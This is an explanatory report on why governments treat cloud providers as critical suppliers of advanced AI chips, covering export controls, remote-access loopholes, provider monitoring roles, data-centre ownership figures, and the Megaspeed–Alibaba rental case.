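# Why governments treat cloud providers as critical suppliers of advanced chips

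## How cloud providers turn advanced chips into a rented service

Cloud providers rent out computing power over a network. Customers send programs and data to machines in a data centre that may be thousands of kilometres away, and pay for what they use without owning or handling the hardware. Many of these machines now contain advanced chips, which are processors that can train or run AI models and are powerful enough to fall under export controls. Most users of these chips rent them, so in practice cloud providers decide who can use them. Governments have therefore come to regulate these providers as suppliers of a strategic technology.

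### From the designer to the customer

Nvidia, whose products supply most of the world's AI computing power, designs chips that end up at large cloud providers such as Oracle, but it does not manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon. Assembly and test firms then package the chips and check that they work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports with both civilian and military uses, set out procedures for foundries and for assembly and test firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

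The finished chip goes into a server, which can reach customers by different routes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, but there are many small resellers around the world.

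Oracle buys the servers but tends to lease the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates who owns the world's AI chips, reports that Oracle has told investors that computing equipment takes the "vast majority" of its capital spending for this reason. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents the machines from Oracle and decides what they compute, using them to train its models and answer its users. Another business may in turn be paying OpenAI for the results.

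Outside investors or a data centre's developer may own part of a cluster (a large group of linked chips) through a joint venture, and an owner may pledge a cluster as security for a loan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, ignores these arrangements and attributes the chips to whichever technology company controls them. It attributes chips rented by an AI developer to the cloud provider.

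### Who rents out chips and who only houses them

The few largest providers are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Meta owns an enormous stock of chips but, unlike the others, has no cloud division, and it rents extra capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, a smaller firm. The other four rent out only some of their chips. Google also needs chips for its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and for search and advertising, and Epoch AI cannot say which of these uses takes the most.

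CoreWeave and Nebius are among the newer firms, often called neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips. They are smaller than the hyperscalers, but by November 2026 both were already running Nvidia's newest racks, as were Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, who may therefore be using another company's chips.

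A data-centre operator runs the building and the machines, and may also be the cloud provider. Some operators supply only space, electricity and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. These operators know how much power a tenant draws, but they have no customer account to inspect and often cannot see who is using the machines.

AI developers generally rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the two companies together used computing power equal to about 2.9 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. xAI was the exception, owning most of the computing power it used before the rocket company SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic and Google. A developer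 with its own cluster can therefore become a cloud provider within months.

Developers rent advanced chips because a large cluster costs a great deal before it earns anything, and because big operators run such clusters more cheaply. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *Governing Through the Cloud*, where they argue for using cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation. They also count firms that supply only themselves as providers, because an AI company could otherwise escape the rules by classing its own use as internal.

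The type of service a customer buys matters as much as who sells it. A customer who rents raw machines (infrastructure as a service) chooses the software, can train a new model, and can take that model away when the contract ends. A customer of a hosted model sends in a question and gets an answer, while the model and the machines stay with the provider. Heim and colleagues exclude hosted models from their definition of a compute provider because users cannot use the chips for anything else.

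Hosted models also make it harder to determine who is using a chip. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for Microsoft's own customers, the developer may have no operational control over the machines and cannot move them to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows each company's accounting for such sales. Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the capacity, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the capacity. The choice of method can change the estimate of a developer's computing power by 10 to 25%.

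### What an export control covers

An export control forbids sending certain goods abroad without government permission. The United States placed such a control on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened it a year later, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes. Whether a chip is controlled depends mainly on its total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation it can do per second. Whether a sale may go ahead also depends on the destination, the end user (whoever will finally have the chip) and the end use (what that user will do with it). A server that can be sold freely to most buyers in a country can still need permission if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

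The permission is an export licence, which usually comes with conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licence applications covering certain chips bound for China and Macau. Under the terms in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also run strict know-your-customer checks, which verify who its own customers are, so that no barred party gains remote access to the chips.

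US export controls still apply after a chip has left the country. A firm in Malaysia may need a US licence to send a server subject to these controls on to China (a re-export) or to hand it to another firm in Malaysia (an in-country transfer). Avellar and Grunewald quote US agencies as saying that "the law follows the goods", and a foreign reseller can face US penalties. But enforcement gets harder with each sale. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they knew it meant to divert the chips to a forbidden user, place or use, though they must ask questions when a deal shows warning signs.

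Many of these rules refer to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Traditionally, the rules depended on whether goods were going to such a country. A headquarters test depends instead on where a company or its ultimate parent company has its head office. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese even if its staff and servers are all in Singapore. The test is useful for rented chips because a chip in Singapore can serve a user in Beijing without crossing a border. BIS applied it to rented computing power in November 2026, through a licence rule for data centres that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises.

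### How much the largest providers hold

Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google leads. It holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

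These figures are estimates, and their reliability depends on Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI uses chip companies' revenue and average prices to work out how many chips they sold. It then divides the chips among owners using analysts' reports and the companies' own statements, and checks the result against each owner's capital spending. The first estimate for Meta failed this check. Analysts had attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had held in 2025, a shrinking part of Meta's budget would have gone to Nvidia during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

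The group adds up different chips by converting each into H100-equivalents based on peak speed. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, and the count leaves out chips smuggled into China. Such errors could move the 71% by some percentage points, but they are unlikely to overturn the finding that a handful of American companies own most of the stock.

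The figure includes all of Meta's chips and those that Google keeps for itself, so it does not measure shares of the rental market. Market surveys do cover rented computing, but they count more than advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research data in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, and that spending includes ordinary storage and web hosting.

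Recent sales suggest that smaller buyers are catching up. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its "Hyperscale" category brought in $60.1 billion, and smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises brought in $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's filing. The hyperscale share was therefore about 56%. Figures in Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* put it at about 69% a year earlier.

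Nvidia's category does not match Epoch AI's five companies, however. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia first told investors that its top five cloud and hyperscale customers made up slightly over 50% of data-centre revenue. Its later tables put hyperscale customers at about 68% for the same quarter, probably because they use a wider definition, which Nvidia (2026) gives as the public clouds and "the world's largest consumer internet companies". The trend within Nvidia's series is still informative, but the series covers only Nvidia's products and so excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

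Capital spending figures are easy to find but hard to convert into estimates of chip purchases, because much of the money pays for other things. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had over $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centres, while Amazon's total includes warehouses.

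*Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) compares Nvidia's hyperscale revenue with the $181.5 billion that the five largest cloud operators spent in the June quarter. Nvidia's revenue equaled 26.8 cents for every dollar they spent, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. If Nvidia's hyperscale category includes other companies, the true ratio is lower. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the five operators are adding less computing power, because some of the money has gone into chips they designed themselves.

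### What governments mean by "critical supplier"

Officials treat cloud providers as critical suppliers of chips for three separate reasons, which can differ between countries and sometimes between offices of the same government. Each reason has led to its own kind of rule, and no single law makes a cloud provider a critical supplier.

American export officials are concerned with how a rival obtains computing power. When it announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said it did not want existing restrictions "circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". On this view, the provider matters because of whom it might serve, and the remedy is to make it refuse certain customers or seek a licence before serving them.

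Regulators of essential services worry about the harm a failure would do. If hospitals, banks and public offices all run on the same few clouds, a breakdown or an attack at one of them could stop many services at once. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility that an attack on widely used AI models could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. Regulators therefore want security and continuity from the provider, whatever the nationality of its customers, and would want them even if the data centre held no advanced chips.

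Governments that cannot make or easily buy enough advanced chips see cloud providers as their country's source of them. India's data-centre policy and the European Commission's plan for AI both call for facilities at home for the sake of national or European sovereignty, but foreign companies may still control those facilities. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. They counted a firm as an operator if it either ran the site or provided the cloud service, and relied on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024. They could not identify an operator for another 36% of the investment, so the American share may well be higher.

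## The case for regulating the provider as well as the chip

If a government controls only the sale of advanced chips, buyers it has barred can still rent the chips' computing power. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that this gap existed in US law because BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, while its chip rules covered only the movement of goods. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip abroad from a provider that needed no licence to serve it.

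Rented chips do nearly everything that owned chips do. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges that renting is more than enough for training the most advanced models, analysing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. Armed forces still need their own hardware for some purposes, such as autonomous weapons. But if a chip control is meant to slow a rival's training of AI models, a sales ban that doesn't cover rentals leaves much of that training unrestricted.

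Providers are also a practical target because there are few large ones, and regulating one lets a government reach all the AI developers it serves. Heim and colleagues compare this with the way governments use banks to detect money laundering, and point out that far fewer firms can host the training of advanced models than can run a bank. But the number of firms that can host it is growing. In comments to BIS, CSET (2024) cited the Indian provider Yotta, which had ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and planned to order another 16,000. A rule for the biggest American providers would not cover such a company.

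Export officials have to judge a chip's buyer before the chip ships, and may learn much later that someone has moved it. A cloud provider, by contrast, bills its customer throughout the rental and can ask new questions whenever the customer wants more machines. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS that controls on rented computing power could therefore be more flexible and precise than controls on chips. A government could, for example, let a foreign university rent a hundred chips but require a licence before it rented ten thousand.

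### Four roles for a provider

In a March 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues introduced the idea of giving cloud providers a full set of regulatory duties. Two of them had already proposed know-your-customer checks for large users of computing power. The new paper placed those checks within four roles for providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft and attack. It guards the building, updates the machines' built-in software and keeps one customer's work separate from another's. This could stop a thief from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The customer also has to train its staff and control who can log in. Heim and colleagues think that even when both do this well, the defences are almost certainly too weak to stop state-backed hackers.

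As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information about who rented which machines and for how long. If an AI system later caused a large financial loss, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it and who was running it. Providers already keep most of this information to bill customers and detect fraud.

Verification takes more work, because the provider has to check what the customer has told it. Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a developer says it used its chips to train several small models, none of which it had to report. The provider can compare this statement with how the machines were used and alert the regulator if the two do not match.

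A cloud provider acting as an enforcer refuses service or cuts it off. It could withhold a large cluster until a developer proves that it has told the government about a planned training run, or reduce the number of machines the developer can use while officials investigate. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification because the evidence for a cut-off may come from the police or an intelligence agency, and a provider that finds a violation may only need to report it.

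The US government was preparing to require some record keeping when the paper appeared. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Parts of the scheme, including record keeping and identity checks, have since returned through export licensing as conditions of a sale. The January 2026 policy on chips for China and Macau requires the recipient to check its customers and the licence applicant to list certain remote users. These are users who are located in any of eight places named in the Federal Register notice, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them.

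The November 2026 rule introduces enforcement. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator without a licence has to drop those customers or risk its supply of new chips.

Security duties come mainly from laws on essential services. Checking what a customer computes has progressed less than any other part of the verifier's role. Export rules depend mostly on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, but the type of work also matters under the November rule, which has an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose what to show users.

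### What a provider can see

How well a provider can do these jobs depends on what it knows about its customers. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers know a good deal about how customers use the machines but normally cannot see the customers' code or data.

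| Information | What it can show | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Who holds the account | Customers can fake much of it |
| Chips rented and hours billed | The most computing power a customer can have used | It does not show what the customer computed |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or like answering users | Customers can disguise the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
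| Activity on each chip | A closer estimate of the calculations done | Only some providers collect it, and customers can disguise it |
| Code and training data | Exactly what the customer is doing | Providers generally cannot inspect it |

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, and they are enough for a rough estimate of how much computing a customer could do. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the rental. A customer with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the provider also multiplies by the share of peak speed it expects the customer to reach. At 40%, the total would be about 10²⁵ operations.

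That is a tenth of the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the customer could train the same model in stages at several providers and stay below the limit at each one. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, because each stage would still run at the speed of a very large training run. They also want governments to keep revising any threshold, since better algorithms let developers train powerful models with fewer operations.

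To tell training from other work, a provider has to look at patterns in power use, chip activity and network traffic. In one test the paper cites, researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips to build a program that recognised ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. A commercial provider would probably do worse, because researchers had run most of the jobs on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

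It is harder to monitor a customer that wants to hide its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could check what another is doing with its chips. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify training from outside signals such as power use if a well-resourced state was trying to conceal it. One alternative was to limit what the machines could do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. It could still send text answers to users, but could not exchange data fast enough to join other groups in a large training run. A provider could set this up without seeing the customer's code, though someone would have to inspect the machines.

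### Reaching a provider in another country

A government also needs legal power over the provider. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Norway. Norway can regulate what happens there under the territorial principle of international law, because the building is on its soil. The United States can regulate the company's conduct there under the nationality principle, because the company is American. If the company's customers are German, Germany may also claim authority to regulate it.

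These claims can conflict, and making one does not guarantee control. In 2018 the United States passed the CLOUD Act after its investigators had trouble obtaining data that American providers stored abroad. Other governments can make similar claims on their own companies. Heim and colleagues note that China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help with the state's intelligence work when told to.

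Richardson and colleagues compiled their list of 775 foreign data-centre projects to estimate how far such claims could reach. Between April and September 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centres or supercomputers. They used the tool only to find sources, and checked every entry by hand. Where Perplexity returned nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. The projects they found were in 123 countries and were worth about $360 billion.

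American operators accounted for 18% of all projects and 48% of the investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, their shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies, including those working inside China, accounted for 8% of all projects and 5% of the investment. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the investment, so building a data centre at home often does not free a government from foreign legal claims.

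The study then combines its result with Synergy Research's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the other 46%, the US government has some claim over about 76% of the total. This figure is much less reliable than the 48%, because Synergy's estimate comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, while the 775 projects include supercomputers and small national clouds.

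The study supports the claim that American companies operate a large share of foreign data centres, but its 48% figure is not a precise estimate of that share. The study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, but a dollar buys less computing power where land or labour is expensive. Some of the investment was for data centres not yet built. Public information on Chinese projects is scarce, which probably makes the American share look too large. But including projects with no known operator lowers the figure, because American companies had about 75% of the investment where the operator was known. The question put to the search tool may also have favoured government-promoted projects over ordinary commercial ones. The data end in 2024, so they miss the building boom of the past two years.

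American ownership does not always bring a foreign data centre under American export rules. In 2023 the main legal route was through rules on "US persons", which include American citizens and companies wherever they are. CSET pointed out that the category does not cover a separately established foreign subsidiary, although it does cover Americans who work there. A foreign provider could avoid a rule on US persons by taking Americans off its China sales team.

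Governments can also regulate the chips themselves, as BIS chose to do in November 2026. Its rule applies to controlled chips anywhere in the world, so a data centre can need a licence whether its owner is Malaysian or American. This approach reaches further, probably because every AI project among the 775 that disclosed its graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, used American designs.

The provider's nationality could become more important if foreign data centres switched to chips that the United States did not control. Chip rules would no longer reach those data centres, but Washington could still give orders to an American operator. Richardson and colleagues therefore rank authority over operators as possibly the second most far-reaching tool the United States has for regulating AI abroad, after export controls on chip technology.

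### Whether renting is safer than selling

The provider's power to end a rental can also support a policy of renting chips to rivals. Renting may be safer than selling if the provider can cut off a customer at any time, because a buyer can keep using its chips for years after relations break down.

CSET came close to making this argument in its early work, where it was looking for workable restrictions. In its 2023 study, it suggested that cloud access could allow "more fine-grained controls" in place of bans on more types of chip, but advised against restricting all users in China because the law was too easy to avoid. In the second part of the series, it considered a narrower ban on serving Chinese military, security and intelligence users.

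The following year CSET again advised against stopping American providers from serving Chinese customers. Its main concerns were that foreign providers could take over the business, China would have more reason to develop its own chips, and Washington would learn less about Chinese AI. CSET also thought few Chinese companies were renting advanced chips abroad, but expected more to do so if the chips available in China fell further behind. Chinese companies have since rented large clusters in other countries, so that part of the case is out of date.

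Tan argues that Washington could let Chinese companies keep renting advanced chips through the cloud, then cut them off quickly if their AI became more threatening. This would work only once, because a cut-off would push China to rely on its own chips. Tan treats this as a reason for restraint for now, but expects the United States to restrict cloud access eventually if it continues to limit China's access to advanced AI.

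The argument for renting out chips is strongest when the alternative is selling them. For the most advanced chips, the alternative has usually been no access at all, so renting adds to a rival's computing power. The comparison with selling has become more relevant since January 2026, when BIS began to consider sales of certain chips to China case by case. But rentals can weaken a government's bargaining position over those sales because, as Tan notes, a Chinese company that can rent the best chips abroad has less need for a licence to buy weaker ones.

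A threat to withdraw access is also weaker if a government is reluctant to carry it out. Much of the new capacity in South-East Asia will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years, so a sudden cut-off would leave data-centre owners with idle machines and lost income. China could retaliate too. After the United States extended its export controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronic parts. The two sides then suspended both measures.

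Rentals may also help American intelligence agencies monitor Chinese AI, because US surveillance law allows them to collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. But Chinese companies know this, and Tan thinks it is probably why they prefer to rent in third countries. CSET expected organisations with military or intelligence links to avoid foreign clouds altogether. If so, the agencies would learn mostly about commercial developers. That could still be useful, but it gives little reason to assume that they would notice military work in time to stop it.

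### Privacy, policing and models that outlast the contract

Any plan to give providers these powers has to specify how much providers may learn about their customers. Heim and colleagues propose that providers monitor only customers who rent enough computing power to train or run the most advanced models. Nearly all of these customers are companies, and European data-protection law mainly protects individuals. Providers would keep most records to themselves and report a customer only when they had good grounds to suspect a violation.

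These limits answer much of the objection for ordinary users, who would never rent enough chips to attract attention. They do less to answer objections to a broader rule, such as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make providers check the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said that it would harm privacy and do little to stop cyberattacks. Companies can also have secrets to protect, and detailed records of chip activity might reveal something about the data they use or how they train their models.

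Foreign customers also have reason to worry because they cannot be sure where the information will go. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy. One remedy the paper suggests is for providers to report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which could then share some of the information with Washington.

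Another remedy is confidential computing, in which a protected area of a chip keeps code and data hidden even from the provider. Customers could use it to prove that they had run a certain safety test without revealing the model. But the method was not ready for routine use in 2024, and it works only for facts that the customer agrees to prove. The same protection would also help a dishonest customer hide activity from the provider.

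Private companies already do some police work, which partly answers the objection that they should not. Banks report suspicious payments, airlines check passengers' identities, and cloud providers have to report images of child abuse. But a cloud provider may be a less independent judge than a bank, because it can have a large stake in its customer's success. Google provides computing power to its own AI laboratory, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which rents Amazon's machines. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners could agree to file false reports. They propose outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for the providers themselves. A company that loses access should also be able to appeal.

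Enforcement also costs money. Tan reports that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, so providers would have to do most of the customer checks. Some foreign data centres might buy Chinese chips to avoid these checks. A rule that covers only the largest rentals would reduce this risk, but it would encourage customers to split their work among several providers.

Trained models are a more serious problem for any policy that relies on cutting customers off. Once a customer has downloaded its trained model, closing the account stops further training with that provider but does not recover the model. The provider may not know the model is dangerous, because some abilities become clear only after training and testing.

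A provider has the most power before training starts, when it can see from the order that a customer will have enough chips for a very large model and can refuse to supply them until the customer has a licence. Once training is under way, cutting off access early may still stop the customer from finishing, but the customer could take the partly trained model to another provider. Keeping the weights inside the data centre would prevent this, and Scher and Thiergart suggest doing so under an international agreement. Few commercial customers would accept that condition, since they usually rent chips to get the trained model.

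## How companies barred from buying chips came to rent them abroad

Almost fourteen years before US officials restricted the sale of AI chips to China, they decided that renting out computing power was not an export. In late 2008, BIS received an inquiry about "grid and cloud computing", in which customers used the internet to run programs on distant machines. BIS (2009) replied the following January that export rules did not cover the service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

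A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It also did not count as the exporter of the data a customer computed, because the customer received the main benefit of that data. Export rules still applied if the provider sent the customer controlled software or unpublished instructions. An American provider also needed a licence for any service that it knew would directly help missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Being aware of a high probability counted as knowledge, so a provider could not ignore obvious signs of such work, but BIS did not tell it to look for them.

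One existing rule did restrict remote access. It let exporters ship certain computers without a licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, in person or over a network. The inquirer argued that nobody could apply this condition to a cloud, where software moved each customer's work to whichever machines were free. BIS agreed, and said the condition did not apply where it was impossible to tell which system a user was on.

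That reasoning doesn't apply well to large AI rentals. A provider that reserves thousands of chips for one customer knows which machines they are and bills for them by the hour. BIS had also relied on the inquirer's statement that providers could not see what their customers were running. It warned that different facts might lead to different duties, but nobody tested how broadly that warning applied.

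BIS took the same view of software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign user who ran a program on an American server received the results but not the program, so no software was exported. Even a foreign government could use certain encryption programs this way without a licence. DeButts (2014), summarising the opinion for technology companies, wrote that it completed the guidance on how they could serve customers abroad "without triggering export authorization requirements".

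Before October 2022, most Chinese companies could buy the best AI chips and install them at home, so being allowed to rent them abroad gave them little extra. The chip controls introduced that month ended those purchases but left the two opinions in place. BIS narrowed the opinions only in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

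### A lawful rental and two other routes

Suppose that in 2024 a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent ordered 1,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia. The sale needed no US licence, because Malaysia was not among the destinations that required one. A company in Beijing then rented the chips for three years. Its engineers logged in from China, uploaded their data, trained a model and downloaded the weights. The rental needed no licence either, because the chips stayed in Malaysia and the provider sent its customer no controlled software.

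If the Beijing company had told its own Malaysian subsidiary to buy the chips, the seller would have needed a licence. Since 17 November 2023, US rules have applied a headquarters test to such sales, which counts the subsidiary as Chinese because its parent is based in Beijing. This would be true even if the chips had stood in the same building and served the same engineers, because the test depends on who buys them.

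If the Malaysian company had instead flown the servers to China without a licence, it would have been smuggling. The user would then have physically held the chips, and no provider could have cut off its access.

Each of these routes needs a different remedy, although news reports often call them all "loopholes". Better customs checks don't prevent a rental in which no chip crosses a border. A ban on sales to Chinese subsidiaries doesn't stop those subsidiaries from renting chips. A licence rule for data centres won't recover servers already smuggled into China.

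Even a lawful rental carried some risk for the provider. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on controls that might apply to chips used to train AI models. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advises data-centre operators to check their duties against it whenever they take on a new customer, add capacity or change a service.

### The year of doubt over subsidiaries

The licence requirement for subsidiaries became uncertain because BIS moved part of it into a new rule and then stopped enforcing that rule. BIS describes the changes in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement began in 2023 as a control on particular buyers. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's scheme for licensing chips worldwide, moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new requirement for every country.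 In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new duties.

The provision contained both an old requirement and a new one added by the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS had stopped enforcing all of it, a seller could ship Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. But BIS could also be read as having dropped only the new requirement, leaving the old one in force. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (CM Trade Law, 2026) describes "industry confusion" over the point.

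On 31 May 2026 BIS chose the stricter reading, saying that the headquarters test still applied and that sellers had needed a licence throughout. The guidance was a rare weekend release, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). On 17 June BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the licence requirement covered servers and other products containing the chips.

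The timing has more than one possible explanation. A paper about the loophole had been circulating in Washington, according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026). Baker McKenzie points to a decision issued just beforehand by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that BIS had never completed the notices to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. The finding did not affect the 2023 requirement, but it may have given BIS a reason to state which rules were in force.

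Sources disagree about whether there had ever been a gap. A BIS spokesperson, quoted by Tolomia (2026), said the guidance was "clarifying export license requirements that have been in place since 2023". The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) says the Commerce Department created the opening with its May 2025 announcement. The two accounts are compatible, because a requirement can remain law while sellers believe, or find it convenient to believe, that nobody is applying it.

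BIS seems to have thought that some chips had reached data centres without a valid licence. Its guidance allows "bona fide operators" of data centres to go on using, storing and servicing their chips until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), reads this as covering data centres that may have received such chips. BIS would have had little reason to offer this relief if no data centre needed it. It did not estimate how many chips were involved or define a bona fide operator, and Baker McKenzie thinks the phrase could cover several kinds of business in the industry.

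The guidance governed only who could receive chips, so a Chinese subsidiary that could no longer buy them without a licence could still rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean provider.

### What prosecutors allege about smuggling

The largest official dollar figures come from smuggling cases. A Senate Banking Committee letter lists schemes that the Justice Department alleges, including $160 million in exports and attempted exports of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and $510 million in diverted servers. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between 2023 and 2025. A month later they announced a second case, in which a Texas man named Hsu pleaded guilty, CyberScoop reported.

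Most of these sums are allegations, and part of the $160 million is for chips that never arrived. The sums also don't measure renting. A company can rent chips abroad without ever handling smuggled ones, and it doesn't need a foreign data centre if it has smuggled chips in China. Smuggling and renting involve the same countries because the chips can legally reach them.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba

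Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell the routes apart. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. That November it became an official Nvidia cloud partner for the Asia-Pacific region, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), which carries reporting by Reuters. Its controlling owner, Alice Huang, transferred her stake to Swiftdata, a Singapore company, in late 2023 but remained chief executive until 2025.

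Megaspeed's best-known customer was Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen family of AI models. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the dealings using company records first reported by Bloomberg. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions was set up in Singapore in July 2023 and signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On 18 June 2024, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance. Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as security. Customs data show that its imports of Nvidia chips began within a week.

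A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Alibaba rent computing power and that the payment was a deposit. This is plausible, because smaller cloud providers often wait for a guaranteed customer before they order chips, and another source told Reuters that such prepayments are common. If the chips stayed in Megaspeed's data centres and Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, Alibaba was doing what the 2009 opinion allowed. If Apex had bought the same chips itself, the seller would have needed a licence, because Apex's ultimate parent is in China.

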